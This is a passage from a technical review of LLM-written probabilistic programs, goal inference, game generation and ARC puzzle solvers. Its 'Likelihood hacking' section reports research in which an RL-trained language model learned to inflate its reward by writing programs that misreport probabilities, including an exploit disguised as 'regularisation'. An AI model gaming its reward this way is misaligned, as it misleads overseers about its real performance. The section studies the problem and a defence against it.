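A program can run without errors and still misrepresent the text. In the canoeing story with a newcomer, the language model's background text describes inexperienced racers as making less effort and probably being less strong. But its program defines an inexperienced racer as one whose strength and effort are both below certain thresholds. When the program then takes it as given that the newcomer is inexperienced, it rules out a strong newcomer, which the text had only called unlikely. Nothing in the architecture would detect this mistake, because the program runs.

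The language model also had trouble with time. People often wrote comments such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4", which the model couldn't express properly until the researchers gave it a library of functions for before, during and after, with an example of how to use them. Even then, one published program looks wrong. In its story, an athlete wins the first match but pulls a muscle that limits them from then on. The background text correctly applies the injury only to later matches, but the program checks for it with a function called "any_previous_time_inclusive". If that name is accurate, the injury also counts in the first match, so the program would treat the athlete as having won while 30% weaker and would overestimate their strength.

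This program also shows why rejection sampling is slow when a story includes unlikely details. It gives an athlete a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, so about 19 out of 20 runs contradict a story in which that happens, even before the match results are considered. In the third experiment, the researchers used 500 samples per program instead of 1,000.

The library for time points to a larger weakness. Wong and colleagues found that the language model could often rearrange concepts from its examples to fit a new sport, but had trouble inventing concepts the examples lacked. Their experiments are reasonable evidence that the model can add a variable for an energy drink, but much weaker evidence that it can create a new kind of concept without a person's help. The experiments used a language model that is weak by today's standards, so newer ones may well do better.

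The programs were also too similar to one another for ten simulated participants to represent ten people with different ideas about canoeing. When the description of canoe racing was shorter, people's judgements changed noticeably, presumably because they filled in the details in different ways. The architecture's average answers hardly changed, with an R² of 0.92 to 0.99 between the two experiments.

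One way to capture such differences is to start from individual people's answers. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes programs that Gemini models wrote to reproduce people's answers to ARC puzzles, in which one infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The researchers collected 93,855 programs for 723 puzzles, and 8,246 distinct programs reproduced people's mistakes. For grids of ten or more cells, they allowed a program's output to differ from the person's answer by up to two cells. A program that reproduces a mistake isn't necessarily the rule the person had in mind, since many programs can produce the same grid.

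Wong and colleagues presented all the evidence at once, but people also revise their ideas as evidence arrives. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) reports that sequential updating of hypotheses written partly in English and partly in code best explained people's behaviour in a range of learning tasks. These hypotheses can be vague about details that the newcomer program had to specify exactly.

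### Averaging over many models

Relying on a single program is risky if some of the programs a language model writes are bad. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, has the language model write about a thousand programs for the same description and averages their predictions. Write *t* for the description, *x* for the data, *z* for the quantity to predict and *m* for a model. Then

$$P(z \mid x, t) = \sum_m P(m \mid x, t)\,P(z \mid x, m), \qquad P(m \mid x, t) \propto P(m \mid t)\,P(x \mid m)$$

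The prior P(m | t) is the probability that the language model writes the program *m* after reading the description *t*. There is no need to calculate it, because a program that the language model is twice as likely to write will appear about twice as often in the sample. The marginal likelihood P(x | m) is the probability that the program assigns to the data after averaging over its unknown quantities. So each program in the sample gets a weight proportional to its marginal likelihood.

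In Domke's simplest problem, a user has recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days and wants a prediction for the next. It rained on 8 days, but the rain came in spells, and it rained on each of the last three days. Two simple models, invented here for illustration, show how the weights work:

| Model | Prediction of rain | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Each day is independent, with an unknown chance of rain | (8 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 0.375 | 1 in 7,354,710 |
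| Each day repeats the previous day's weather with an unknown probability | (17 + 1) / (21 + 2) = 0.783 | 1 in 263,340 |

In each model, every value of the unknown probability is equally likely beforehand, and in the model with spells, the first day is a coin flip. The data are about 28 times as probable under the model with spells as under the other model, so its prediction gets 28 times the weight. The weighted average of the two predictions is 0.77, compared with 0.58 for an unweighted average.

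Domke's results were similar. An unweighted average of the 960 programs that worked gave 0.573, and the weighted average gave 0.793. Domke compares the weighted average with the share of neighbouring days that had the same weather, which he gives as 14 out of 21. The correct count for his data is 17 out of 21, or 0.81, which makes the weighted average look less surprising.

The other problems had more mixed results:

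| Problem | Programs that worked | Effect of weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of a coin, with three descriptions | 82.8% to 96.6% | Many programs contributed, and the results reflected each description |
| A politician's popularity, from polls | 55.5% | Little obvious benefit |
| Temperatures in several cities | 71.9% | Little obvious benefit |
| Gold along a rod, 30 tests | 1.2% | Sensible predictions |
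| Gold along a rod, 150 tests | 0.4% | Clearly better than a flat average |

Each problem has only one or two datasets, so these examples illustrate the method more than they test it. Weighting often comes close to choosing a single program, as it did in the polling problem and the larger gold problem, where one program received essentially all the weight. In such cases the method is mostly a search for one good model, which the language model has to write at least once. Domke's analysis shows that more programs are needed when the data favour models that the language model rarely writes. For the gold problem, he had the language model write 16,384 programs, of which only 71 worked with the larger dataset.

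Wong and colleagues effectively give their ten simulated participants equal weight. This makes sense for predicting what a group of people will say, because every person's opinion counts however well it fits the evidence, but it makes less sense for predicting an event such as rain.

### Likelihood hacking

A language model can also repair a program after it is written. *RefineStat* (2025) reports that language models often write flawed statistical programs when asked directly. Its method runs standard diagnostics on each program and has a small language model rewrite the prior or the likelihood when the results are unreliable.

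Weighting by marginal likelihood has a different vulnerability, because the program itself reports how probable the data were. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, studied programs that report inflated figures. A genuine model has a total probability of 1 to divide among all the datasets that could have occurred. If Z(y) is the marginal likelihood that a program reports for dataset *y*, it should satisfy

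$$\sum_y Z(y) = 1$$

with an integral instead of a sum for continuous data. Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as breaking this equation for at least one setting of the program's inputs.

Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, and a fair-coin model gives each a probability of 1/8. Adding a line that increases the logarithm of the score by 3 multiplies every probability by about 20. Each outcome then has a "probability" of about 2.5 and the total is about 20, although the model predicts no better than before. Another trick is to look at each flip before predicting it, which lets the program give every outcome a probability of 1, for a total of 8.

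To see whether a language model would find such tricks, the researchers trained one with 4 billion parameters to write programs for three coin flips. They used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward was the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. They trained the model twice, for 29 and 28 steps, with about 800 programs per step. Every five steps, they checked a few programs by adding up the probabilities of all eight outcomes, which should total 1. In each run, one of the eight programs checked at step 5 already failed. One exploit, labelled "regularisation", the name of a respectable statistical technique, gave a large bonus for estimating that the coin was nearly fair.

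Exploits remained rare, however. A genuine model of coin flips cannot report a probability above 1, and only 64 of 17,522 working programs in one run and 42 of 17,042 in the other did so. About 4% of programs used the function that adds arbitrary amounts to the score, but the prompt had listed it as allowed. Across seven untrained language models, fewer than 1% of programs contained any apparent exploit. Exploits appeared quickly during training, but the runs were too short to show how common they would eventually become.

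Domke's method involves no such training, which makes exploits less likely. But it gives more weight to programs with high scores, so if one program among a thousand had an inflated score, it could receive nearly all the weight.

Karwowski and colleagues address this problem with a restricted programming language that has three rules. A program must score each data point exactly once, before using it for anything else. It can't add arbitrary amounts to the score, and it can't add two probability distributions together without averaging them. They proved that every program in this language satisfies the equation. For such programs, a higher expected score on new data always means the model's distribution is closer to the true one.

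The rules also exclude some legitimate programs. The researchers examined 1,163 models in Stan, a widely used statistical language, and found that 62% already followed the rules or needed only mechanical changes to do so. They project that two additions would raise this to 79.5%. A common obstacle was the improper prior, a prior whose total isn't 1, which statisticians often use for convenience.

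There is little evidence that the rules work during training. A checker for another language, PyMC, rejected all 20 exploits that the researchers had collected, but they tested it on only one honest program. In a training run, a checker based on the Stan version penalised 8 of 4,800 programs, five of them because a comment mentioned a forbidden function. The theorem also doesn't establish that a model is sensible, since a program that leaves out Sam's injury can still satisfy the equation.

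### Using the language model's own probabilities

Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, have a language model fill in one variable at a time instead of writing a program. For Sam, the system would start with guesses about strength and effort. It would then hide the strength and have the language model choose a new value, given the effort, the injury and the loss. Next it would do the same for effort, and so on. The values from many rounds are samples from a joint distribution.

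This approach can include anything that someone can describe in words, but it lacks the consistency of a program. The language model's probabilities for strength given effort may not fit its probabilities for effort given strength. Under a mild assumption, the process still settles on a single distribution, which Choi and colleagues describe as a compromise among the language model's separate judgements. A weak athlete might win under this compromise, though one never wins in the program for Sam.

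Choi and colleagues tested the method on simple distributions, such as whole numbers from 0 to 99 with equal odds. When Llama-3.1-8B produced one number at a time, it produced some far more often than others. When it wrote a list, the overall spread was better, but each number depended on earlier ones. Resampling greatly reduced both problems. Some bias remained in a version of the model trained to follow instructions, because resampling can't remove a bias that affects all the language model's judgements.

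As a language model writes a program, it assigns a probability to every alternative at each point in the code. These probabilities are normally discarded, but in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026) save those for digits and operators such as "+" and use them to draw many variants of the program without running the language model again. In their example, the task is to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime, and the language model writes 0 + 2. Redrawing the first digit can change this to the correct 2 + 2.

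Accuracy rose by up to 7% on tests of mathematics and coding, where a checker could pick the best variant. For a program like Sam's, the method could correct the number that sets how much an injury matters, but it couldn't add the injury if the language model had left it out.

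## Generative models of goals

The athletes in Wong and colleagues' stories all wanted to win, so the language model didn't have to infer their goals. Outside sport, people rarely announce their goals, and an observer has to infer them from a few actions. People also invent new goals, as children do when they make up a game. Inferring and inventing goals are both hard because there are far too many possible goals to list.

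### Inferring a goal by inverse planning

Inverse planning assumes that people choose fairly efficient ways of getting what they want. The observer works out what a person would probably do under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to find the goals that best explain what the person did. This is straightforward with five possible goals but slow with hundreds, because the observer has to plan separately for each one.

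*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied the harder case with a game called Block Words. Someone spells a word by stacking lettered blocks, and the observer tries to guess the word before it is finished. Nine to eleven blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words.

Their model starts with a prior over words, based on how common each word is. A planner then estimates C(s, a), the cost of the cheapest way to spell the word *g* from the current arrangement *s* if the next action is *a*. The planner does only a limited amount of searching at each step, so its estimates may be wrong, as a person's might be. The probability of an action follows what is known as a Boltzmann rule:

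$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C(s,a')}}$$

The number β sets how reliably people choose the more efficient action. They choose at random when β is zero and almost never make a mistake when it is high.

Suppose two goals are equally likely beforehand and the person has two possible actions. The action they take costs 3 more than the other under the first goal and 3 less under the second. With β = 1, a person with the first goal would take this action with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, and a person with the second goal would take it with probability 0.95. The probability of the first goal therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. With β = 0.25, which describes a much more careless person, it would fall only to 0.32.

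To avoid planning for every word, the model considers only a few at a time. A letter-sequence model, which has learned which letters tend to occur together in English words, proposes ways to complete the towers built so far. If someone puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", it might propose "pink". If the person then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" is still a natural completion of "ink" but no longer a sensible goal, because the "t" would have to come off again. The planner counts that extra move against "pink".

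A particle filter combines the suggestions with the planning. It keeps a small set of weighted guesses, called particles. After each action, it adds new suggestions, lowers the weight of old guesses that explain the action badly, and randomly selects which guesses to keep, favouring those with high weights. A new guess gets the importance weight

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g, \pi_{1:t}, s_{0:t}, a_{1:t})}{q(g \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

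The numerator is the joint probability of the goal, the plans π that lead to it, and all the arrangements and actions so far. The denominator is the probability that the letter model proposes the word. Dividing by it stops a word from seeming likely just because the letter model proposes it often. For example, if two words are equally common and explain the actions equally well, but the letter model proposes one of them four times as often, each proposal of that word gets a quarter of the weight that a proposal of the other gets.

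### The Block Words experiment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in four conditions and showed eight of them to each of 100 people. In the first condition, completing the visible letters was enough to find the word. In the second, some obvious completions made no sense given the actions, as with "pink". The third had misleading early moves, and the fourth had long or uncommon words. People could type any number of guesses at each pause and delete them later.

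The researchers compared people's guesses with the full model, with exact inference over all 145 to 807 possible words, and with the letter model's suggestions alone. They measured the overlap between two distributions by summing the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If people were evenly split between "take" and "make" and a model put all its probability on "take", the overlap would be 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

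| Compared with people's guesses | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Suggestions filtered by planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 |
| Suggestions alone | 0.30–0.32 |
| Other people's guesses | 0.44 |

These gaps are small. The best version of the model closes only about a third of the distance between exact inference and the level at which people agree with each other. The researchers also chose its settings, including the number of particles (two) and the method of picking a tower to complete, to maximise overlap with these same responses. With a cruder method that completes any tower at random, the overlap was 0.29 to 0.32, about the same as for exact inference.

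Zhi-Xuan and colleagues may also have helped the model by excluding 139 of the 800 responses because the person added guesses but never deleted any. They attribute this to people not following the instructions, which is plausible, but the exclusion also removes people who may not have been filtering their guesses at all.

Individual scenarios are better evidence, because the researchers designed them so that the theories would make different predictions. When the obvious completions made no sense, people were considerably more accurate than the letter model alone, so they must have considered how much effort the actions took. When the word was "chump" and the moves suggested "jump" or "hump", most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability earlier, since it includes every word from the start. People therefore seem to use the letters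 to think of possible words and also reason about the actions, although the experiment is much weaker evidence that they use this particular algorithm.

The method is better supported as engineering. Exact inference took 7.3 seconds per action on a laptop, while the particle filter took 0.08 to 0.95 seconds with similar accuracy. With only two particles, though, the results varied a lot from run to run.

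### Language models as judges of goals

The letter model works because the goals are words. A language model is an obvious source of suggestions for everyday goals, and it might be able to judge them without a planner.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each problem came with a list of possible goals and some or all of a person's actions in order. The comparison method picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks observed. Landmarks are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take at some point. An answer could name several tied goals and counted as correct if the true goal was among them.

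| Method | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions | Average number of goals named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3, then 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9, then 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6, then 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1, then 1.8 |

GPT-OSS leads when given few actions mostly because it names more goals. GPT-4o did not improve even when given all of the person's actions. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior knowledge of such problems and failed to combine the evidence.

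GPT-OSS, a small open model, surprisingly did better than GPT-5.4. Every model was instructed to write its scores before its explanation, but GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while the two commercial models produced about 900 to 1,200. GPT-OSS had probably worked through each problem before giving any scores. If so, the experiment partly measures how much the models reasoned, and GPT-5.4 might have done much better if allowed to reason longer. The instructions also left out the fact that some actions might be missing, which led some models to treat the sequence as impossible.

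A different approach has the language model describe the situation and leaves the inference to a planner. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for short animations on a grid. A language model reads the instructions and writes the rules of the environment, the possible goals, and what the character can see. It also identifies the object in each cell. An inverse planner then computes the probabilities.

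In one maze, a player heads for a key and the observer has to guess which of four gems the player wants. If the instructions say that each key opens one door, the move suggests the player wants gem B. When only that sentence was changed, to say that keys can be reused, the same key also gave access to gem A, and both people and the system rated A and B about equally likely.

On two older tasks, about a student choosing a food truck and an astronaut crossing difficult terrain, the system's answers correlated with people's average judgements at 0.75 to 0.87. When the researchers gave the written rules and goals back to the same language model and asked it to do the inference itself, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.20. This is a good test of what the planner adds, because the description of the situation stayed the same. But the language model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model even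 then. OpenAI's o3, answering without a planner, matched people about as well as the full system in four of the five maze games and did worse in the one with reusable keys (0.52 against 0.75). Today's models might close that gap.

The goals were also easy to propose, since the instructions named the gems. A planner needs explicit rules, which nobody can write for most social situations. Some systems therefore use a language model for the probabilities as well. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model both suggests the hypotheses and estimates how likely each step is. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what the robot's human partner would do under each goal and compares these predictions with what the partner did. Such systems can handle more situations, but they depend on their language models for the judgement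 that GPT-4o lacked.

### Proposing goals and testing them with a planner

A robot that copies a person's movements will usually fail when the objects are in different places. If it can work out what the person was trying to achieve, it can make its own plan. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents the person's intention as a short Python program. The program takes a description of the objects in a scene and returns goals, their order, and any constraints. For "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order", it finds whatever utensils are present and sorts them by size.

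The robot sees only one to three demonstrations, without a description in words. A model trained on images and text proposes programs that might explain the demonstrations, and a motion planner scores each program. The model then uses the scores and the planner's diagnosis of what went wrong to propose better programs.

The planner compares what the person did with what they could have done. A detour past the sink is evidence that the person wanted to go there, but only if a shorter route was available. The comparison also favors more specific programs that fit what the person did. Suppose only 1 in 20 of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster would keep it upright throughout. If the person keeps it upright, the demonstration is 20 times as likely under a program that requires this as under one that doesn't.

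In a simulated tabletop world, the researchers tested the inferred programs on new arrangements of objects. On tasks about where to put objects and in what order, 58.9% of attempts succeeded after three demonstrations, compared with 22.4% when the model had to check its own proposals without the planner. After one demonstration, the success rates were 30.4% and 18.7%. On tasks with conditions or counting, the success rates after three demonstrations were 24.0% and 14.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

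The system found the right program as often as people did when it had five guesses and they had one, so this isn't really human-level performance.

Zandonati and colleagues also tested the system on four long tasks with a real robot arm. It found the right program for three of them, while the versions without the planner's scores found none. Given three demonstrations, it produced a successful plan in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scoring. A version that also left out the detailed scene description did better than 10% but still much worse than the full system. Four tasks is a small sample. Removing the planner also removed its feedback, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from choosing among programs and how much from writing better ones.

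The programs can refer only to actions the planner already knows, which are picking up, moving and placing, so no program the model proposes could correctly explain a demonstration of pouring.

### Relationships and the actions people didn't take

Sometimes the hard part of interpreting an action is thinking of the alternatives to it. If two people bite from the same burrito, an observer will probably guess that they are close, but not if there was no other way for both of them to eat. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, use a language model to suggest what else the pair could have done and to score every action for how well it satisfies their desire, how much effort it takes, and how much it exposes them to each other. A Bayesian model then uses these scores to infer how close they are.

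The model adds discomfort to the physical effort of an action:

$$\text{discomfort} = \text{risk} \times (1 - I)^{\gamma}$$

Here *I* is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort.

In an invented example, γ = 1 and sharing bites has a risk of 4. The discomfort is then 0.4 for close friends (*I* = 0.9) and 3.6 for colleagues (*I* = 0.1). If the pair could instead fetch a knife, which takes an effort of 1 and has no risk, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 predicts that friends share bites with probability 0.65 and colleagues with probability 0.07. If friends and colleagues were equally likely beforehand, seeing the pair share raises the probability that they are friends to 0.90. If there is no knife and the only alternative is to go hungry, with a penalty of 5, even colleagues would share with probability 0.80, and seeing the pair share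 raises the probability of friendship only to 0.55.

Chen and colleagues report that the model captured people's inferences about desires, surroundings and relationships across six experiments with 1,554 participants. They preregistered their plans, but the reported results include an extension they added later, which gives more weight to alternatives that are relevant to the question. The model covers only one aspect of relationships, how formal or intimate they are, which the researchers chose in advance. The language model fills in the actions and their scores, but it does not determine what kinds of cause the model considers.

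### Games as programs

All these systems explain what someone has already done. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, studied how people come up with new goals. They put participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system, which produced 98 usable games.

The researchers translated each game by hand into a domain-specific language, a small programming language designed for the purpose. A simplified program for throwing a ball into a bin looks like this:

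```
throw_to_bin:
    once   the player holds the ball
    hold   the ball is moving and the player isn't holding it
    once   the ball is in the bin
score: number of times throw_to_bin happens
```

"Once" means that something is true at one moment, and "hold" means that it stays true for a while. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone playing to work out the score. The same parts can appear in many games. Ignoring which objects were involved, the researchers found 126 different "once" and "hold" structures. The five most common made up nearly half of all uses, while 63 appeared a single time.

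People's games also showed common sense about physics. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. The language has no rule against stacking balls, so a system that combines its parts at random will produce many games that are impossible or pointless.

### Searching for new games

To tell good games from bad ones, Davidson and colleagues gave each game a fitness score:

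$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

The vector φ(g) contains 89 features of the game, such as its length, whether it mentions anything it never uses, and how well its parts fit together. Two of them indicate whether anyone in the recordings ever did what the game requires. The weights θ determine how much each feature counts.

Ninety-eight games are very little to learn from, so the researchers made bad examples by damaging the good ones. They deleted a random part of a game and grew a new part in its place using the rules of the language. Doing this 1,024 times for each game gave 100,352 damaged games, most of them grammatical but slightly nonsensical. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

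$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_k e^{f(g_k^-)}}$$

where g⁺ is a real game and the g⁻ are damaged ones. This puts most of the effort into damaged games that score nearly as well as real ones. For example, if a real game scores 3 and two damaged ones score 3 and 0, the loss is 0.72. Lowering the better damaged game by three points reduces the loss to 0.09, while lowering the worse one by three points reduces it only to 0.69.

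A search for the highest score alone would produce many versions of the same game, so the researchers used an evolutionary method called MAP-Elites. It divides the possible games into 2,000 cells according to how many throwing, stacking, sorting and other elements they contain, and whether they need setup. At each step, the method picks a stored game and changes it at random or combines it with another. The new game goes into its cell if the cell is empty or the new game scores higher than the one already there.

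The search started from random programs, not from people's games. It filled the cells with games, 94% of which scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game. People's games occupied only 47 of the 2,000 cells, so nearly all the generated games combined elements in ways that no participant had tried.

### How people rated the games

Another 100 people rated games on seven five-point scales without knowing each game's source. The researchers compared 30 human games with 30 generated games from the same cells ("matched") and 30 from cells that no human game occupied ("unmatched"). The table shows how much higher the human games scored. The differences are on the underlying scale of a statistical model that allows for strict raters and unusual games, not in points on the five-point scales. An asterisk marks differences unlikely to be due to chance.

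| Rating | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04* |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02* |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 | 0.89* |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40* |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Helpful for learning about the room | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Difficult | −0.20 | −0.19 |

The matched games scored about as well as the human ones, and they weren't just copies, since Davidson and colleagues found substantial differences in how they played. The researchers call them indistinguishable from human games, which is a slight overstatement because raters agreed poorly with each other and the uncertainty for "human-like" allows a true difference of up to about 0.7, half the gap for unmatched games.

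The way the games were presented may also have hidden some differences between human and generated games. GPT-4 turned every program, including those for human games, into a short English description. This treated both kinds of game equally, but it removed the participants' own wording and may have made awkward generated games sound more natural.

The unmatched games are the more interesting test because they combine familiar elements in new ways. In one, the player throws golf balls and also places blocks. Each activity would make sense in some game, but the two have no apparent connection. Such incoherence probably explains the lower ratings, although the researchers didn't test this directly. The true gap may be larger than the table shows, because they dropped the 10 games with the lowest fitness from the 40 unmatched games they sampled.

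A language built from reusable parts guarantees that a new combination will run and produce a score, but not that anyone would want to play it. Removing the features that measure how well the parts fit together made the generated games noticeably worse. Higher fitness predicted that people would find a game more understandable, fun and human-like, but less creative, which suggests that the fitness measure favours typical games.

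Davidson and colleagues suggest that language models could help with coherence and replace the manual translation. Language models can already write scoring programs for goals that a person describes. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) mentions Eureka, a 2023 system that writes such a program from a task description and revises it according to how well it works, though a person still has to think of the goal.

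Davidson and colleagues also hope to use their programs as the prior in inverse planning, so that an observer could recognise a made-up game by watching someone play it. Their follow-up, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment*, studies this problem with goals that people created in a physics game. The original generator would need changes to serve as a prior, because it keeps one game for each cell regardless of how common that kind of game is among people. An observer needs to know, for example, that someone holding a ball is much more likely to be aiming for the bin than playing a game nobody has thought of before.

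## Hybrid systems and general-purpose models on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers designed most of the hybrids in the earlier sections for one kind of task, such as adding digits or answering questions about pictures, but people use large language models for tasks nobody planned for. If these models can handle unfamiliar tasks reliably, there is less reason to build explicit structure by hand.

### The dispute over scale

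In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need", meaning that bigger networks with more data and computation will be enough. They point to persistent problems with symbolic reasoning in large models. They consider hybrid systems the most promising approach, particularly for applications that need structured knowledge, explanations and trust.

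The best-known argument on the other side is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that used more computation later overtook these programs. Sutton was objecting to knowledge that people put in by hand, not to symbols as such. He recommends two general methods, learning and search, and the search that beat the world chess champion in 1997 was classical symbolic AI.

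Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, counts Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code as a hybrid. Its leaked source code includes a 3,167-line file of mostly if-then rules, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. Marcus concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling.

The leaked code doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show how much the rules contribute. To find out, one would have to run the same rules with a weaker language model, and the same language model with simpler rules. A reader of the essay commented that the symbolic parts filter the output of a very wasteful generation process.

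Marcus's definition of a hybrid is also very wide. It includes any language model that runs code, and therefore nearly every current assistant. This makes it hard to test the claim that hybrids do better than pure networks, because few pure networks are left for comparison.

### What the structure does and who wrote it

Hybrid systems use explicit structure in different ways. In DeepProbLog, the rules are part of the model, so the system must use them to produce every answer. In other systems, the structure is a tool, such as a calculator or planner, which the network may call correctly, call with the wrong input, or ignore. The structure can also be a checker that only accepts or rejects the network's output, so the network still has to produce a good answer itself.

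Marra and colleagues point out that the companies behind today's leading models already use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, both as tools and as a source of training signals. The researchers also distinguish encouraging a model to obey a rule from enforcing the rule. A penalty during training only encourages obedience, whereas a "shield" that checks each action and blocks forbidden ones can enforce the rule if the system perceives its surroundings correctly. Even with enforcement, a badly chosen rule can make the results worse.

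Sutton's argument applies to rules that a person writes in advance, but much less to a program that a language model writes to solve a new problem.

### ARC puzzles

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which any hole completely enclosed by a blue shape turns yellow, while a stray red cell stays as it is. The solver has two attempts to produce the whole output grid, and an attempt fails if even one cell is wrong.

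In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger explain why ARC-AGI puzzles are hard for both symbolic and learned systems. No two puzzles have the same rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance, and two to six examples are far too few for ordinary training. But the rules use only basic ideas such as movement, counting, and same or different, so most people can solve most of the puzzles. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, leaves out puzzles that a brute-force search can solve and usually combines two or more rules in each puzzle.

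A solver can check a proposed rule on the example pairs before using it. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* reconstructed people's mistakes on the first version of ARC as programs. Of the wrong answers its programs reproduced, 20.9% came from rules that fit some of the examples and only 1.7% from rules that fit them all. If the reconstructions are right, people could have caught nearly all of these mistakes by checking every example.

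### Hybrids on ARC-AGI-2

Das and colleagues built a hybrid around Grok-4, a language model from xAI. Ordinary code first takes the most common colour as the background, groups touching cells into objects, and records each object's size, position and holes. A second language model, o4-mini, then searches five times for any of 22 hand-designed patterns, such as "fill an enclosed hole". The system keeps the three patterns it finds most often and gives them to Grok-4 as a hint along with the puzzle.

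The system can also have Grok-4 answer several times and take a vote on the colour of each cell. The table shows the percentage of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles that each version solved:

| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Several answers and a vote | 17.5% | 24.4% |

The hints therefore added 5.5 to 6.9 points, or about seven or eight of the 120 puzzles. Das and colleagues also quote a score of 16.0% for Grok-4 alone, close to their own 15.0%.

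Some of this improvement may come from using more models to process each puzzle rather than from explicit structure, since two other language models helped write the hints (Claude Opus 4 described ambiguous shapes). The hints are also only loosely structured. If the system can't run a pattern as a program, it checks only that the hint refers to real objects, fits the visible changes and recurs across the examples. Grok-4 may then ignore the hint, which Das and colleagues list as one cause of failure.

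The researchers designed the 22 patterns after studying 100 training puzzles, and they acknowledge that the patterns won't transfer unchanged to other tests. On KiVA, a set of visual analogies, the same approach raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 30.7% to 51.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 76.0% to 79.0%, but the researchers had to design a new set of patterns by hand.

Das and colleagues reached 30.8% by combining their hybrid with a solver that uses none of the hybrid's patterns. This solver, which Berman describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, has Grok-4 write 30 possible rules and then revises the best ones. It states the rules in English, whereas Berman had previously used Python programs. English can express a vague idea that is awkward to program, but a language model then has to carry out each instruction, so testing the rules on the examples is less strict.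 When Das and colleagues ran this solver by itself, it got 26.6%, slightly more than their hybrid.

Das and colleagues also say that their hybrid alone solved 37 puzzles, 33 of them through its patterns. But 37 out of 120 is 30.8%, the score of the combined system, so it is unclear which system this count describes.

### AlexNot, a solver with no neural network

At the other extreme, Case and Danger's AlexNot contains no neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses the examples, meaning the one that best balances brevity and accuracy. An evolutionary search changes and combines candidate programs, guided by hand-written pattern detectors.

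AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public puzzles (13.33%). Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, which Case and Danger calculate is over 5,000 times cheaper than leading 2025 contest entries with similar or better scores. The result is good evidence that symbolic search can solve some puzzles with rules that its programmers never saw. Case and Danger don't suggest that the field should return to purely symbolic AI.

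They then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. AlexNot may have added roughly 4 to 7.5 points, because sources disagree on NVARC's score alone. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives it 24.03% on the contest's private puzzles, while Das and colleagues list it at 27.6%. The gain shows that the two systems solve different puzzles, but not that one of them needs to be symbolic, since Das and colleagues got a similar gain by combining two solvers that both rely on Grok-4. The labels are also unreliable here, because Case and Danger call NVARC purely neural and Das and colleagues call it a hybrid.

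### General-purpose models on the same puzzles

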